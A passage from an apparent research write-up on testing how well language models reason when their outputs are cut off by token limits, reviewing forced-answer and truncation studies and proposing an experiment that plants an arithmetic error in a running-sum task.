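Researchers already have several ways to force an answer. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes two for multiple-choice questions. In the strict version, the tester sends a new request with thinking turned off, includes the model's reasoning so far, and allows 48 tokens for an answer and a confidence rating. In the other, the tester closes the reasoning where it stands, writes "Answer:" and allows four more tokens. The second version stays closer to the original run, but the tester must be able to edit the raw text that the model continues.

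A tight limit on the forced answer is important because a model that continues its calculation there could repair an earlier mistake. The tester would then no longer be measuring the model's state at the point of the loss. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some models, when stopped very early, continued their reasoning in the answer section, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only the answer.

A single forced answer can also mislead. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced an answer after every reasoning step and found that, on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed briefly and then reverted about three times per output. It would be safer to ask for the total at several of the last steps and compare each reply with the correct value for that step.

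A model forced to answer early may give a different total from the one written in its working. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) explains that the model can still use its internal activations from all the earlier text, so a correct forced answer might come from information that the working doesn't state. In the same study, a second model read only the unfinished text and predicted the answer, or replied "N/A" if the text wasn't sufficient. For a running sum, an ordinary program can replace the second model and read the written total.

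The model might also find the answer without using the working. In Su and colleagues' competition tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about half the problems with no written working. This is less likely in the running-sum task, because the large models that Sinha and colleagues tested couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one message without working.

Existing results from forced answers don't show how good the working is when an answer is lost. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of the working and then forced an answer. Models retained most of their accuracy, and some wrong answers became right. But this working came from outputs that had finished normally, so it may be better than the working in outputs with lost answers.

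Nie and colleagues compared finished and truncated outputs on grade-school problems with a limit of 512 tokens. They found that 99.0% of the finished outputs were correct, versus 31.8% of the truncated ones, even after attempts to recover partial answers. But the truncated outputs came from problems that needed more tokens, and their working was incomplete, so every step could have been right up to the cutoff.

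### Planting an error

Even if lost outputs contain more errors than readable ones on the same problem, the errors may not have caused the losses. To find out, a tester could take a readable output, add 10 to the total at step 20, delete everything after that total and let the model continue. A second copy would keep the correct total and continue from the same place.

Both copies have 80 numbers left to add. If the altered copies lose more answers, the planted error must be responsible. The tester should then repeat the comparison with a much higher token limit. If the difference disappears, the model was using up its tokens on checks and could still give an answer. If it remains, the error disrupted the working in a way that more tokens don't fix.
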